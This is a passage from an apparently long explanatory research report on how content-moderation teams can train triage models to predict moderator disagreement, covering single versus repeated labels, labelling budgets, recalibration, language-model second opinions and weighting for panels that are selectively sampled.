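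Other results fit less well with single labels as the main cause. A model can learn *M* from single labels but not how *p* varies around it, so if single labels were the main cause, predictions of disagreement should worsen more than predictions of the majority. But the drops in AUROC were nearly equal, at 0.066 for the majority and 0.065 for disagreement (rater-blind). Disagreement did lose more relative to guessing, keeping 67% of its advantage over 0.5 compared with 84% for the majority. However, *D* comes from the same predictions as *M*, so anything that makes those predictions worse will affect both.

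The increase from 30% to 60% of comments needing panels is even weaker evidence against single labels. The strategy behind both figures uses only *M* and the first decision. A model can learn *M* from single labels, so the smaller dataset and the harder comments are the more likely causes. The researchers did not test this inference.

A third model offers some support for it. Koshy and colleagues trained the model for the finished version of Venire on 3,369 decisions from the real r/ChangeMyView log. On the same 200 test comments, it had an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.84, close to the crowdworker-trained model's 77% and 0.85 for the majority vote. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores may be based on different reference labels. It suggests that a model can learn from a modest log which comments moderators remove, but the researchers give no disagreement score for this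 model.

The toxicity experiment may also understate what several labels can do. With five labels per comment, the researchers could have trained a model to predict splits directly, as Raghu and colleagues did for medical images. The gap between the experiments therefore doesn't measure how much the best use of a log with several labels per case would improve on a log with one.

### Studies that vary the number of labels

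No published study seems to have compared one label per comment with several on moderation data while keeping everything else the same. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) comes close, keeping the training items fixed and varying how many people's labels the model is trained on for each.

The main dataset contains 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A smaller test used 990 conversations, each rated as safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Kohli measured the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement on new items, where 1 is perfect.

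| Labels per training item | Sentence pairs | Conversation safety |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all raters | 0.482 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.569 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.608 | 0.715 |
| 20 | 0.633 | 0.736 |
| All (100 or 58) | 0.652 | 0.771 |

The first row uses the majority vote rather than one person's label, so the jump between the first two rows does not show the value of moving from one label to three. If 70% of people would call a certain kind of conversation unsafe, the majority label is always "unsafe", and the model learns to be certain. Single labels would be "unsafe" 70% of the time, so with enough examples the model could learn the right share. A model trained on single labels might therefore do better than the one in the first row.

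The study suggests that disagreement takes more labels to learn than the typical answer. With three labels per conversation, the model achieved 90% of the possible improvement in matching the overall distribution of answers, but only 62% of the possible improvement in identifying contested conversations. Kohli calls the safety result exploratory because that dataset differs from the main one in several ways. Still, we would expect this pattern if *M* is easier to learn than *D*.

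Softening every label by a fixed amount did not produce the same benefit. It makes the model less confident about every case but does not teach it which cases people disagree about. Kohli tried five strengths of softening, for example lowering the majority label from 100% to about 93%, and the correlation on the sentence pairs stayed between 0.45 and 0.49.

In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) tested 20 methods on ten image datasets, varying both the share of images with labels and the number of labels per image. They conclude that one label is not enough, because models matched the spread of human answers better when each image had more labels. But giving every image more labels also increases the total, so this finding alone does not show that repeated labels are better than the same number of labels on new images.

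### The missing experiment

The toxicity data could be used to separate these explanations, because one can discard labels and see what happens. Three training sets would be enough for the basic comparison:

| Training set | Comments | Labels per comment | Total labels | Average labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80,715 | 5 | 403,575 | 23 |
| Thinned | 80,715 | 1 | 80,715 | 5 |
| Concentrated | 16,143 | 5 | 80,715 | 5 |

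The full and thinned sets contain the same comments, so comparing them measures how much performance a team loses by having an ordinary log instead of five votes on every comment. This loss combines the effects of having no repeated labels and having 80% fewer labels in total.

The thinned and concentrated sets each contain 80,715 labels, so comparing them tests whether that many labels are more useful on as many different comments or in groups of five. If the two models perform equally well and both fall short of the model trained on the full set, the problem is the shortage of labels. If the model trained on the concentrated set predicts disagreement better, repeated labels have a value of their own that outweighs the loss of variety.

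Thinning leaves a model that learns about individual raters with fewer labels from each one. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) tested such a model on three datasets and found that it performed poorly on the one with fewer than 20 labels per person. The thinned set has about five per person, so a model trained on it might do badly because it has too little data on each rater.

One solution is to remove raters instead of individual labels. The researchers could keep a random fifth of the raters. If raters saw comments at random, about 54,000 training comments would still have at least one label. The researchers could keep one label for each of these comments and compare that set with the same comments and all five of their original labels. Both sets would average about 16 labels per rater, so the model would have about the same amount of data on each rater. Repeating the experiment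 with a model that ignores rater identity would provide another check.

All the models should use the same version of BERT and the same untouched test comments. About 16,100 test comments are enough to measure the AUROC for disagreement to within about 0.01. The tuning labels also need thinning. Kohli tuned every model on the full set of human answers and warns that a team with few labels throughout might see less improvement.

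The results will also depend on which labels are kept, so the researchers should repeat the thinning several times. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) provides a useful template, although it addresses a different problem, estimating regressions from human judgements. It compares one vote per item with five at the same total number of votes, and draws random samples so that each larger sample contains the smaller ones. This makes differences between sample sizes less likely to come from an unlucky draw.

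To explain the gap that Koshy and colleagues found, the experiment also needs a much smaller training set of 3,280 toxicity comments with one label each, the same size as the Rule 2 set. This comparison should use models that ignore rater identity, because the average rater in the toxicity data gave only 31 ratings and matching the 96 training labels per person is probably impossible. If cutting the full dataset to this size lowers the AUROC for disagreement by about 0.065, the change in the amount and arrangement of labels is enough to account for the rater-blind gap. A second small set, with five labels on each of 656 comments, would show whether the amount or the arrangement matters. If cutting the dataset hardly lowers the AUROC, the likelier causes are the harder comments and the different task, and collecting second labels would not remove them.

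## Spending a labelling budget: new cases or second opinions

Before launching a triage model, a team that can get 2,000 extra labels from its moderators could label 2,000 new comments or get two decisions on each of 1,000. New comments give the model more examples of the language and situations it will have to handle, while second opinions show where moderators disagree. Some experiments with fixed budgets have favoured new comments and others second opinions, largely because they measured different things.

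### Ten labels each for 500 examples

The best-known argument for repeat labels comes from *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021). Its main task was the sentence-pair judgement that Kohli later used. The paper compared two training sets of about 150,000 labels each. The first had 150,000 sentence pairs with one label each. The second replaced 5,000 of those pairs with 500 other pairs that had ten labels each.

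The repeated labels came from ChaosNLI, an earlier project that had collected 100 labels for each sentence pair. Zhang and colleagues randomly drew ten of each pair's 100 labels for training and tested the models on 500 different ChaosNLI pairs.

They measured how far the model's predicted shares were from people's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a moderation decision, this would be

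*p* ln(*p*/*M*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *M*)),

which is zero when *M* equals *p*. If 60% of a team would remove a comment, a prediction of 95% gives a divergence of 0.56 and a prediction of 87% gives 0.23. These values are close to the worst and best results in the middle column below, which are for the ChaosMNLI part of the data.

| Training method | KL, 150,000 labels | KL, 6,000 labels |
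|---|---|---|
| One label per example | 0.572 | 0.753 |
| Repeated examples shuffled in with the rest | 0.370 | 0.422 |
| Repeated examples duplicated to balance the rest | 0.293 | 0.421 |
| Repeated examples used for a final round of training | 0.216 | 0.414 |
| MixUp | 0.288 | 0.409 |

With the larger budget, only about one example in 290 has ten labels, so shuffling these examples in with the rest dilutes their effect. A final round of training on them alone works much better. With the smaller budget, the training order matters little because 500 of the 1,500 examples have repeated labels.

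The smaller budget is also the harsher test, because repeating labels cut the number of different sentence pairs from 6,000 to 1,500. The model's accuracy against the majority of the 100 new labels still did not fall. It was 52.6% with single labels and 53.1% when the final round used repeated labels.

MixUp trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels. It did slightly better than the final round at 6,000 labels, and adding unlabelled sentence pairs, with the model's own predictions as labels, lowered the divergence further to 0.384. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one collection of sentence pairs and tested on another, MixUp was 48% accurate and the final-round method 32%, although their divergences were similar. A team that borrows another community's model might face a similar mismatch between the training data and its own cases.

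The study's second task was tagging names in a text with their types. Repeating labels raised the F1 score from 15.4 to 16.7 at a budget of 500 labels. But there were more than 10,000 possible tags and a name could have several correct ones, so a second label often supplied another right answer. In moderation, a second moderator answers the same yes-or-no question as the first.

It made little difference which sentence pairs got several labels. The researchers tried the 1,000 pairs that were hardest for a model to learn, the easiest, the most ambiguous and a random selection. The easiest pairs helped slightly less than the others. Using five or 20 labels per pair instead of ten also made little difference. Random selection is convenient for a moderation team because the same comments can also be used to estimate how often moderators disagree.

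In the main comparison, however, the examples with repeated labels came from the same collection as the test examples, while the single labels came from older datasets with different annotators. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the ChaosNLI annotators answer. The accuracy figures for 150,000 labels fit this explanation, because the final round raised accuracy from 57.8% to 64.6% against the new annotators' majority, but only from 62.8% to 63.8% against the original labels. A final round on ChaosNLI pairs with one label each would have separated this effect from the benefit of repeated labels.

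In a test with 1,000 labels on the sister dataset ChaosSNLI, the gain from repeat labels was also much smaller than the fall in divergence from 0.572 to 0.216. Labelling 500 sentence pairs twice gave a divergence of 0.453, compared with 0.467 for labelling 1,000 pairs once.

### How much recalibration can recover

Models trained on single labels were overconfident. Zhang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and rises as the probability spreads out. In a run on the full training set, the single-label model's predictions had an average entropy of 0.414, compared with 0.732 for people's answers.

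An obvious remedy is to make every prediction less confident. Temperature scaling does this by multiplying the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability from the favoured answer to all the answers, either in the predictions or in the training labels. The researchers set the strength of each method so that the predictions' average entropy would match people's.

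| Model, full training set | KL | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.799 | 0.414 |
| Single labels, temperature scaling | 0.324 | 0.720 |
| Single labels, smoothed predictions | 0.347 | 0.722 |
| Single labels, smoothed training labels | 0.372 | 0.701 |
| Final round on repeated labels | 0.180 | 0.868 |

Temperature scaling recovered about three quarters of the improvement in KL. The model trained on repeats was still the best, even though its average entropy was higher than people's.

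The remaining quarter matters more for triage than its size suggests. Suppose a model gives two comments an *M* of 0.90 and 0.95, so their disagreement scores are 0.18 and 0.095. Halving the log-odds of both predictions changes *M* to 0.75 and 0.81, and raises the disagreement scores to 0.375 and 0.30. The first comment still has the higher disagreement score. With two possible decisions, temperature scaling never changes how a model's *M* ranks comments by *D*, so it cannot improve the AUROC for disagreement.

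Kohli found almost the same thing with three possible answers. Temperature scaling raised the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement only from 0.487 to 0.491, whereas training on all 100 labels per item raised it to 0.643.

A large fall in KL can thus come mainly from correcting confidence, which a team can do without second opinions. Ordinary log entries are enough to calibrate *M*, at least for comments like those in the log. The reason to pay for repeat labels is to learn which comments divide the team. Zhang and colleagues evaluated divergence, accuracy and average entropy, none of which measures that directly.

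### Where one label per case wins

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion about repeats. It compared two uses of a 12,000-label budget, labelling 12,000 examples once or labelling 4,000 examples three times and training only on the majority vote. The tests covered three models of very different sizes and four language tasks, including detecting offensive posts. Single labels gave better results every time, and majority voting was the worst method tested.

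They also tested a compromise in which a model trains on 10,000 examples with one label each, and then the 1,000 examples whose labels look most suspicious get two more labels each. The best version chose the examples with the largest loss, where the model's prediction was furthest from the recorded label.

| Use of 12,000 labels | Offensive language | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
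| 4,000 examples, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 examples with the reference labels (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 |

These scores are averages over the three models, and higher is better. Relabelling suspicious examples helped very little on average. For offensive language, the largest model did worse with relabelling, at 85.4 compared with 86.0 for single labels.

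This kind of relabelling would also be a poor way to learn about disagreement. It selects comments whose recorded decision looks wrong, so it will overrepresent conflicts, as reversals in a moderation log do. The majority vote then discards the minority's answer.

Repeat labels do not always lower performance so much. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to spend a fixed labelling budget when training models to find objects in images. On chest X-rays, where radiologists often disagreed about abnormalities, 15,000 images with one label and 5,000 images with three both gave a precision score of 13.4. On scanned historical documents, where annotators mostly agreed, the score fell from 42.7 for 1,922 images labelled once to 41.1 for 966 images labelled twice. Repeat labels seem to lower performance less when people disagree more, although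 two datasets are not enough to establish this.

### Keeping the votes separate

Part of the loss from majority voting comes from discarding votes. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) use a simplified mathematical model to compare training on every vote as a separate example with training on one majority vote per case. In their model, each case has *m* labels, and all labellers apply the same underlying rule with some randomness. Votes are nearly unanimous on a comment that clearly breaks the rule and mixed on a borderline one.

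If the statistical model fits the way people label, the variance of the learned rule is proportional to 1/(*nm*) with separate votes, where *n* is the number of cases. With majority votes it is roughly proportional to 1/(*n*√*m*). Cheng and colleagues keep the number of cases fixed, but one can rewrite their rates for a fixed budget of *B* = *nm* labels:

| Training labels | Variance for a budget of *B* labels |
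|---|---|
| Separate votes | 1/*B* |
| Majority votes | √*m*/*B* |

With separate votes, it makes no difference whether the labels go to new cases or repeats. With majority votes, repeats are wasteful, and at three labels per case a team would need roughly √3, or 1.7, times as many labels for the same precision. That figure is only a guide, because the rates describe how errors grow with *m* and leave out constants, but the disadvantage is consistent with majority voting's worse results in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

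Training on majority votes also makes the model overconfident. If 60% of a large team would remove a comment, a majority of three removes it 65% of the time and a majority of nine removes it 73% of the time. The model learns these higher figures. According to Cheng and colleagues, the exaggeration of the model's scores grows in proportion to √*m*.

They argue that majority votes are more robust. If the statistical model is wrong, for instance because labellers differ in reliability, extra separate votes on the same cases stop improving the rate at which the model learns the rule, but majority votes still help. Majority votes are still badly calibrated, so they suit a team that needs to know which way most moderators lean but not how large the split is.

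The theory leaves out the main reason to collect label pairs for triage. It assumes that all labellers follow the same rule, so none of them consistently holds, for example, that political descriptions are never insults. In its well-fitting case, the model's inputs also include everything that affects the chance of removal, so one label per comment is enough for both *M* and *D*. A triage model whose input omits the thread does not meet this condition.

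### When the answers diverge

The two main experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they scored models differently. Chen and colleagues scored each model against one correct label per case, and a wide range of examples helps a model learn that label. Zhang and colleagues used the spread of people's answers, which a model learns better when some cases are labelled more than once. The label-once theorem of Khetan and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues' experiment, concerns a single correct answer.

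A triage model needs both new comments and second opinions. New comments help it estimate *M*, which requires recognising many forms of rudeness, spam and sarcasm. Learning how much *D* overstates disagreement requires pairs of decisions on the same comment, but perhaps only a few hundred if the team corrects *D* for broad groups of comments. Most communities already have a large log of single decisions that grows every day without extra work, but second opinions are scarce.

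However, a few repeat labels do not accurately measure disagreement on an individual comment. On a comment that splits a large team evenly, three moderators will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Kohli found that the correlation between disagreement in a small sample and disagreement among all 100 annotators was 0.44 with three labels, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, likewise warn that neither the majority vote nor the vote shares reliably measure uncertainty about a sentence pair's label. They use a statistical model of the whole set of votes instead. Training should therefore treat votes as separate evidence that the model can combine across similar comments.

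Test data are different, because the team wants to know how contested each case is. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using different numbers of cases and raters, and fitted the simulations to real datasets, including the toxicity ratings used for Venire. For every dataset, at least one measure could reliably separate the models with 1,000 labels or fewer, and the smallest sufficient budget nearly always used more than ten raters per case. Extra raters helped most with measures that use the whole spread of answers, and less with accuracy against the majority answer.

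Their fit to the toxicity data can also help with planning. It spreads the share of people who would call a comment toxic almost evenly between 0 and 1 (a beta distribution with parameters 1.37 and 1.33). Two random raters would then disagree on 36% of comments. Suppose a team wants to estimate this overall rate with 2,000 new labels:

| Use of 2,000 new labels | Standard error, percentage points |
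|---|---|
| 1,000 new comments, two labels each | 1.5 |
| 400 new comments, five labels each | 1.2 |
| 2,000 logged comments, one added label each | 1.1 |
| 1,000 logged comments, two added labels each | 1.0 |

Five labels per comment beat two because five votes contain ten pairs. Reusing logged decisions is better still, since the first label is free. The last two rows assume that a random moderator made the first decision, which is not quite true of a real log. Their results are close enough that a team can choose one second opinion per comment, which is simpler and covers twice as many comments.

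### Can a language model give the second opinion?

Second opinions from a language model would take no moderator time. They would be useful only if they differed from the first moderator's decision about as often as a colleague's would, and on the same comments.

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 24,000 cases from their public moderation logs, half of them disputed. Each model received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and had to either approve or remove the comment. The researchers treated the last action in the log as correct. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Deciding by coin toss would score 0.5 if approvals and removals were equally common, and slightly less otherwise.

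The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 on disputes involving a bot. On disputes between humans it scored about 0.51, hardly better than guessing. In a separate analysis of disputed cases, it had an estimated 46% to 60% chance of matching an individual moderator's action in typical communities. It matched moderators more often when the text gave clear evidence for the outcome, and slightly more often when the moderator was experienced.

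The low score on human disputes is partly unavoidable. If 60% of a team would remove a comment, even a perfect model of the team can predict one moderator's decision only 60% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against letting these models settle disputes, but weaker evidence about whether they could help find disputes. The score of 0.61 on undisputed cases is more worrying, because those decisions should be easier to predict. Newer models, or models that can read the thread, might do better.

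In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) examined a separate question, whether models reproduce the spread of human answers. They asked 32 language models to judge the same items and compared the share of models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. They then worked out how many randomly chosen human labels per item would give the same squared error.

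| Items | 32 models are worth |
|---|---|
| Three sets of language-inference questions | 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 human labels |
| 1,000 comments judged for toxicity | 1.5 human labels |

By this measure, one person's label on each comment is worth 1, so asking 32 models about toxicity was only moderately better than asking one person. The models make many of the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove. On the inference questions, Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panel to 64 similar models would add at most about 0.12 of a human label.

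Asking the same model again in a different way does not solve this. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, models changed some of their answers. But in 86 of 91 comparisons, the new answers were still more closely related to the other models' answers than independent changes would have been. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues go further and treat each generated answer as a separate participant. They vary the answers by changing the generation settings, among other methods. The amount of variation depends on the settings chosen, so a team using this approach would have to check it against real moderators.

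Language models can also make moderators appear to disagree when they don't. If the thread determines whether "Marxist" is an insult, as in the second world described earlier, a model given only the comment will contradict about half of the moderators' unanimous decisions. If the team records the model's labels as second opinions, these comments will look as contested as comments that moderators really disagree about.

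A language model's answer is better used as an extra input to the triage model than as a vote. The triage model can then learn, from cases that two people have labelled, whether the answer helps predict when moderators will disagree. The team still needs human second opinions, but it might need fewer if the answer is useful.

### Allocating 2,000 labels

Suppose a community has ten moderators and a log of 5,000 human decisions with the moderators' names. Each moderator agrees to provide 200 extra labels. At a minute per comment, including time to open the thread, this takes each of them three hours and 20 minutes. One reasonable allocation would be:

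| Labels | Who judges what | Labels per moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | A second moderator judges each of 1,200 random comments that a colleague has already decided | 120 |
| 500 | All ten moderators judge the same 50 random comments | 50 |
| 300 | One moderator judges each of 300 random comments that only a bot has handled | 30 |

This split puts most of the budget into second opinions because the log already covers a wide range of comments. No published experiment has tested this exact split.

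Using the first 1,200 labels as second decisions on comments that already have one produces 1,200 label pairs, twice as many as labelling new comments twice. The team should choose recent comments whose threads are still intact and assign the second moderator at random. It should hide the first decision and whether the comment is still visible on the site, which would reveal that decision. If moderators disagree on 20% of the comments, the team will have 240 conflicts and 960 agreements.

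These pairs show how often a colleague would contradict a decision from the normal queue, which is what a triage model needs to predict once the first moderator has acted. The disagreement rate between two randomly chosen moderators could differ, because the first moderator here chose which comments to handle.

The 50 shared comments fill this gap. With ten votes on each, the team knows the removal share *p* almost exactly, apart from slips, and can compare strict and lenient moderators on identical material. It can also calculate how often a panel of three would have changed the outcome, which it cannot do from pairs alone. Ten votes per comment is the most this team can provide, and it is close to the number of raters that Pandita and colleagues found useful for testing. With only 50 comments, though, the overall disagreement rate would still be uncertain by roughly five percentage points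 either way.

The 300 new cases extend the log to comments that moderators have never judged. A model trained only on the existing human decisions would have little evidence about them.

The team should keep the 50 shared comments and 300 of the label pairs for testing. It can train the model on the old log and the 300 new cases first, then use the other 900 pairs for a final round, as Zhang and colleagues did. It should keep each vote as a separate example with its moderator's name. The final round should also include some of the log, because a model that finishes training on a small set may fit it too closely.

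A team with a weaker log should divide its budget differently. If its model often mispredicts ordinary held-out decisions, the team needs more new cases before it can learn much about disagreement. A new community with no log might label 1,400 comments once and 300 twice. The model would then have 1,700 different comments to train on, about half as many as Venire's final model had, and the team could use the 300 pairs to estimate a disagreement rate of 15% to within about four percentage points.

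## Retraining on panel decisions

A team that uses panels collects second opinions as part of its ordinary work, so Koshy and colleagues suggest retraining Venire's model after enough panel decisions have built up. They did not test this. The votes need careful handling because panels mostly cover comments that somebody already doubted, some panels end as soon as two people agree, and voters may have seen the model's predictions.

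### A game that learned from its jurors

The closest working example is the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Players could report a suspected cheat, and other players watched replays as jurors and decided whether to convict. The game's developer, Valve, added VACnet, a neural network that examines 140 of a player's shots and estimates the chance that a juror would convict. According to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, VACnet sends suspects to the jurors and learns from their verdicts.

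Valve kept the player reports as a second source of cases. Jurors convicted in 80% to 95% of VACnet's cases but only 15% to 30% of those players submitted. If VACnet had trained only on its own cases, it would have had few examples of innocent players and few of cheats it could not already detect. John McDonald, the Valve programmer who presented the system, says the player reports let VACnet pick up new kinds of cheating as jurors discover them. In his summary of the talk, McDonald (2018) adds that regular retraining does this within hours of a cheat's appearance.

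VACnet shows that such a loop can run at large scale, but its task is easier than Venire's. VACnet predicts the verdict on whether a player cheated, while a triage model has to predict whether the jurors will disagree. Social networks have a similar loop, in which reviewers' labels train the enforcement models. According to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), the content those reviewers see comes from the enforcement systems or from user reports. No published system seems to retrain on repeat reviews to predict disagreement.

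### How a team could retrain its model

A moderation team could run the loop as follows:

1. Train the model on the ordinary log, including the moderators' names.
2. Secretly draw 5% of new cases at random as they arrive. If nobody starts a panel on a drawn case, start one automatically after the first moderator has decided.
3. Record every panel vote separately, with the circumstances in which the moderator cast it.
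4. Set aside half of the drawn cases for testing. Continue training the model on the other panel votes, mixed with entries from the log.
5. Compare the new model with the old one on the test cases, and keep the better one.
6. Use that model to recommend panels, and return to step 2.

The record in step 3 should include who voted, when, in what order, and under which version of the rule. It should also show whether each voter had opened the model's predictions, and whether the panel began because a moderator flagged the case, a pop-up recommended a panel, or the case came from the random draw.

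A moderator's reason for starting a panel matters too. Two of the six moderators who tried Venire sometimes started one because they thought a comment should be removed for something other than Rule 2. Another would start one after noticing that they disagreed with the writer, to keep their own bias out of the decision. A model that treats all these panels as evidence of a borderline Rule 2 case will learn to mark some clear Rule 2 cases as borderline.

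Random panels need not delay decisions. One moderator Koshy and colleagues interviewed suggested that panels could work like an appeals process, reversing decisions without delaying them. When a case is randomly selected for a panel, the first moderator's decision could take effect immediately while two colleagues vote without seeing that decision.

The drawn cases make a fair test set because they are chosen at random, but there will be few of them at first. A queue of 1,000 cases a week yields 500 drawn cases in ten weeks, of which 250 are for testing. If moderators disagree on 16% of those 250, the team can measure an AUROC of 0.65 only to within about 0.10. Running both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, but a small improvement will still be hard to distinguish from chance.

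### Panels on cases that somebody doubted

Suppose moderators flag 200 of a week's 1,000 cases for a panel, and the first two voters disagree on 40% of them. On the other 800, two voters would disagree only 10% of the time. That makes 80 disagreements in each group, so the disagreement rate across all 1,000 cases is 16%, compared with 40% among the panel cases alone.

This is an instance of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss the trial only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a team finds out whether colleagues disagree only if somebody starts a panel. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju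 and colleagues. It also notes that medical researchers had long studied a close relative, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test.

A model trained on selective labels predicts something narrower than its users think. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the prediction as the chance of an outcome among people for whom a human already expected that outcome. A model trained on panel decisions would predict the chance of disagreement among cases that a moderator already found doubtful.

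The team could correct for this by comparing flagged and unflagged comments with similar wording, but only if the wording explains why moderators flagged some and not others. The reason may lie in the thread, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that one cannot adjust for a factor nobody recorded. The 2018 paper on expert consistency adds that the usual corrections assume every case had a reasonable chance of getting a label. A case that experts agree is clear may have almost no chance of getting one.

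Random panels solve both problems because the team sets the chance of selection itself. In the example, the draw adds panels on 5% of the 800 unflagged cases, which is 40 panels with about four disagreements. Each of these panels stands for 20 unflagged cases, so it gets a weight of 20. The flagged panels stand only for themselves. The estimate is

(80 × 1 + 4 × 20)/1,000 = 16%.

Without the weights, the team would count 84 disagreements in 240 panels, or 35%.

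The weights give the right estimate on average, but they magnify chance variation. One disagreement more or fewer among the 40 random panels moves the estimate by two percentage points. The standard error is 3.8 points, so chance could easily produce an estimate of 12% or 20% in any one week. If the team had spread the same 240 panels at random over the whole queue, the standard error would have been 2.4 points. Ten weeks of data under the current design reduce the standard error from 3.8 points to 1.2.

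### What a deployed sampling system shows

Pinterest uses the same kind of weighting every day to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for over a year. It is more likely to select popular and risky-looking posts, and it weights the sample to correct for this. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of it.

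Their dashboards show how much precision the weights cost, using the Kish effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the example above, it is

1,000²/(200 × 1² + 40 × 20²) ≈ 62.

By this rule of thumb, the 240 panels are worth about 62 random ones. The rule gives a somewhat low figure here because the heavily weighted cases seldom produce a disagreement and therefore vary less than the queue as a whole.

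In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score progressively worse at recognising violations. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. If a moderation team's triage model deteriorates, it will send the wrong cases to panels. The team can expect its weighted disagreement rate to become less precise but still be right on average.

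The simulation also varied how strongly sampling favored risky posts. A moderate preference made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by popularity alone. A very strong preference made the interval almost three times as wide as the moderate preference did, because the few low-risk posts in the sample then carried very large weights. A team could likewise sample 20% of the cases its model scores as doubtful and 5% of the rest, with weights of 5 and 20, but it should not let the lower rate approach zero.

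Pinterest uses these labels only to measure prevalence and does not train its enforcement models on them. The system is therefore good evidence for the weighting but provides no evidence about retraining.

### Should the training use the weights as well?

Active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people label next, has the same bias problem as panels that a model recommends. Beygelzimer (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used weights to correct this bias while limiting the extra variance. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, later proved that suitable weights remove the bias in estimates of a fixed model's error, provided that every case has some chance of selection. If a model always picks the highest-scoring case, they suggest choosing at random some of the time, as the 5% draw does. Their weights are more complicated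 because they cover a model that picks cases one at a time from a shrinking pool, whereas a constant weight of 20 is enough for an independent draw at a fixed 5% rate.

Removing the bias did not always produce a better model. For a simple linear regression, the weights improved predictions on new data. For a neural network that classified pictures of handwritten digits, they made the predictions slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes the estimate of its error too low, while a training set full of hard examples makes the estimate too high. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second.

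Venire's model is a large neural network, so a team might reasonably train it without weights and use the weights only for testing and calibration. The digits experiment is an imperfect guide, though, because it selected images using information the network also had. Moderators select comments partly by reading the surrounding threads. If the model hasn't read those threads, unweighted training can teach it that every comment with a certain wording is contested. The safest course is to train the model both with and without weights and compare the two versions on the drawn cases.

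### When the first vote starts the panel

Venire's pop-ups create a less obvious selection problem. The pop-up warning of at least 80% disagreement depends on the decision a moderator has just entered, so the first vote, as well as the comment itself, affects whether the comment gets a panel.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that 80% of the team would remove each of 1,000 comments. If the first moderator approves a comment, the pop-up appears, and we assume for simplicity that the moderator always follows it. If the first moderator removes the comment, it goes to a panel only if the 5% draw selects it.

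| First vote | Comments | Panels | Second voter disagrees | Weight | Weighted disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 200 | 200 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Remove | 800 | 40 | 8 | 20 | 160 |

The unweighted panels show disagreement on 168 of 240 comments, or 70%. With the weights, the disagreement rate is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%, which is the correct value (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

The weight has to reflect the chance of a panel given the first moderator's vote. A weight based on the comment alone would leave the estimate at 70%, because each of these comments had a 24% chance of a panel before anyone voted, so each panel would get the same weight of about 4.2.

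Moderators will ignore some pop-ups. The team cannot know how likely this is, but it doesn't need that probability to weight the panels. A panel that began because of a flag or a pop-up gets a weight of 1, and a panel that happened only because of the draw gets a weight of 20. If a moderator dismissed a comment's pop-up, the comment is treated like those that had no pop-up, because only the draw could still send it to a panel. This works only if moderators do not know which cases the system has drawn. Otherwise, a moderator might not flag a case because it will get a panel anyway.

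### Who turns up to vote

Even a random panel can have unrepresentative voters. Venire lets any team member vote on an open panel rather than assigning particular people, so the most eager members will probably cast most of the votes.

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found this pattern in a much larger voting system, Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate explanatory notes on posts. A small minority supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings. These users were selective about what they rated and more politically polarised than contributors overall. Rerunning the public algorithm with different pools of raters changed which notes it would display.

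The effect may be weaker on a moderation team because moderators share a rule and know each other. Training with the moderators' names also helps, but the model still needs votes from everyone. For random panels, the system should choose the second and third voters by chance and ask them directly.

### Panels that stop at a majority

Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree, as in the simulations by Koshy and colleagues, saves work but distorts any average of the votes on each comment.

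Suppose again that 80% of the team would remove a comment. The first two voters both remove it with probability 0.64, which gives a removal share of 1, and both approve it with probability 0.04, which gives 0. They split with probability 0.32. The third voter then brings the share to 2/3 with probability 0.8 or to 1/3 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.6. The expected share is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.832.

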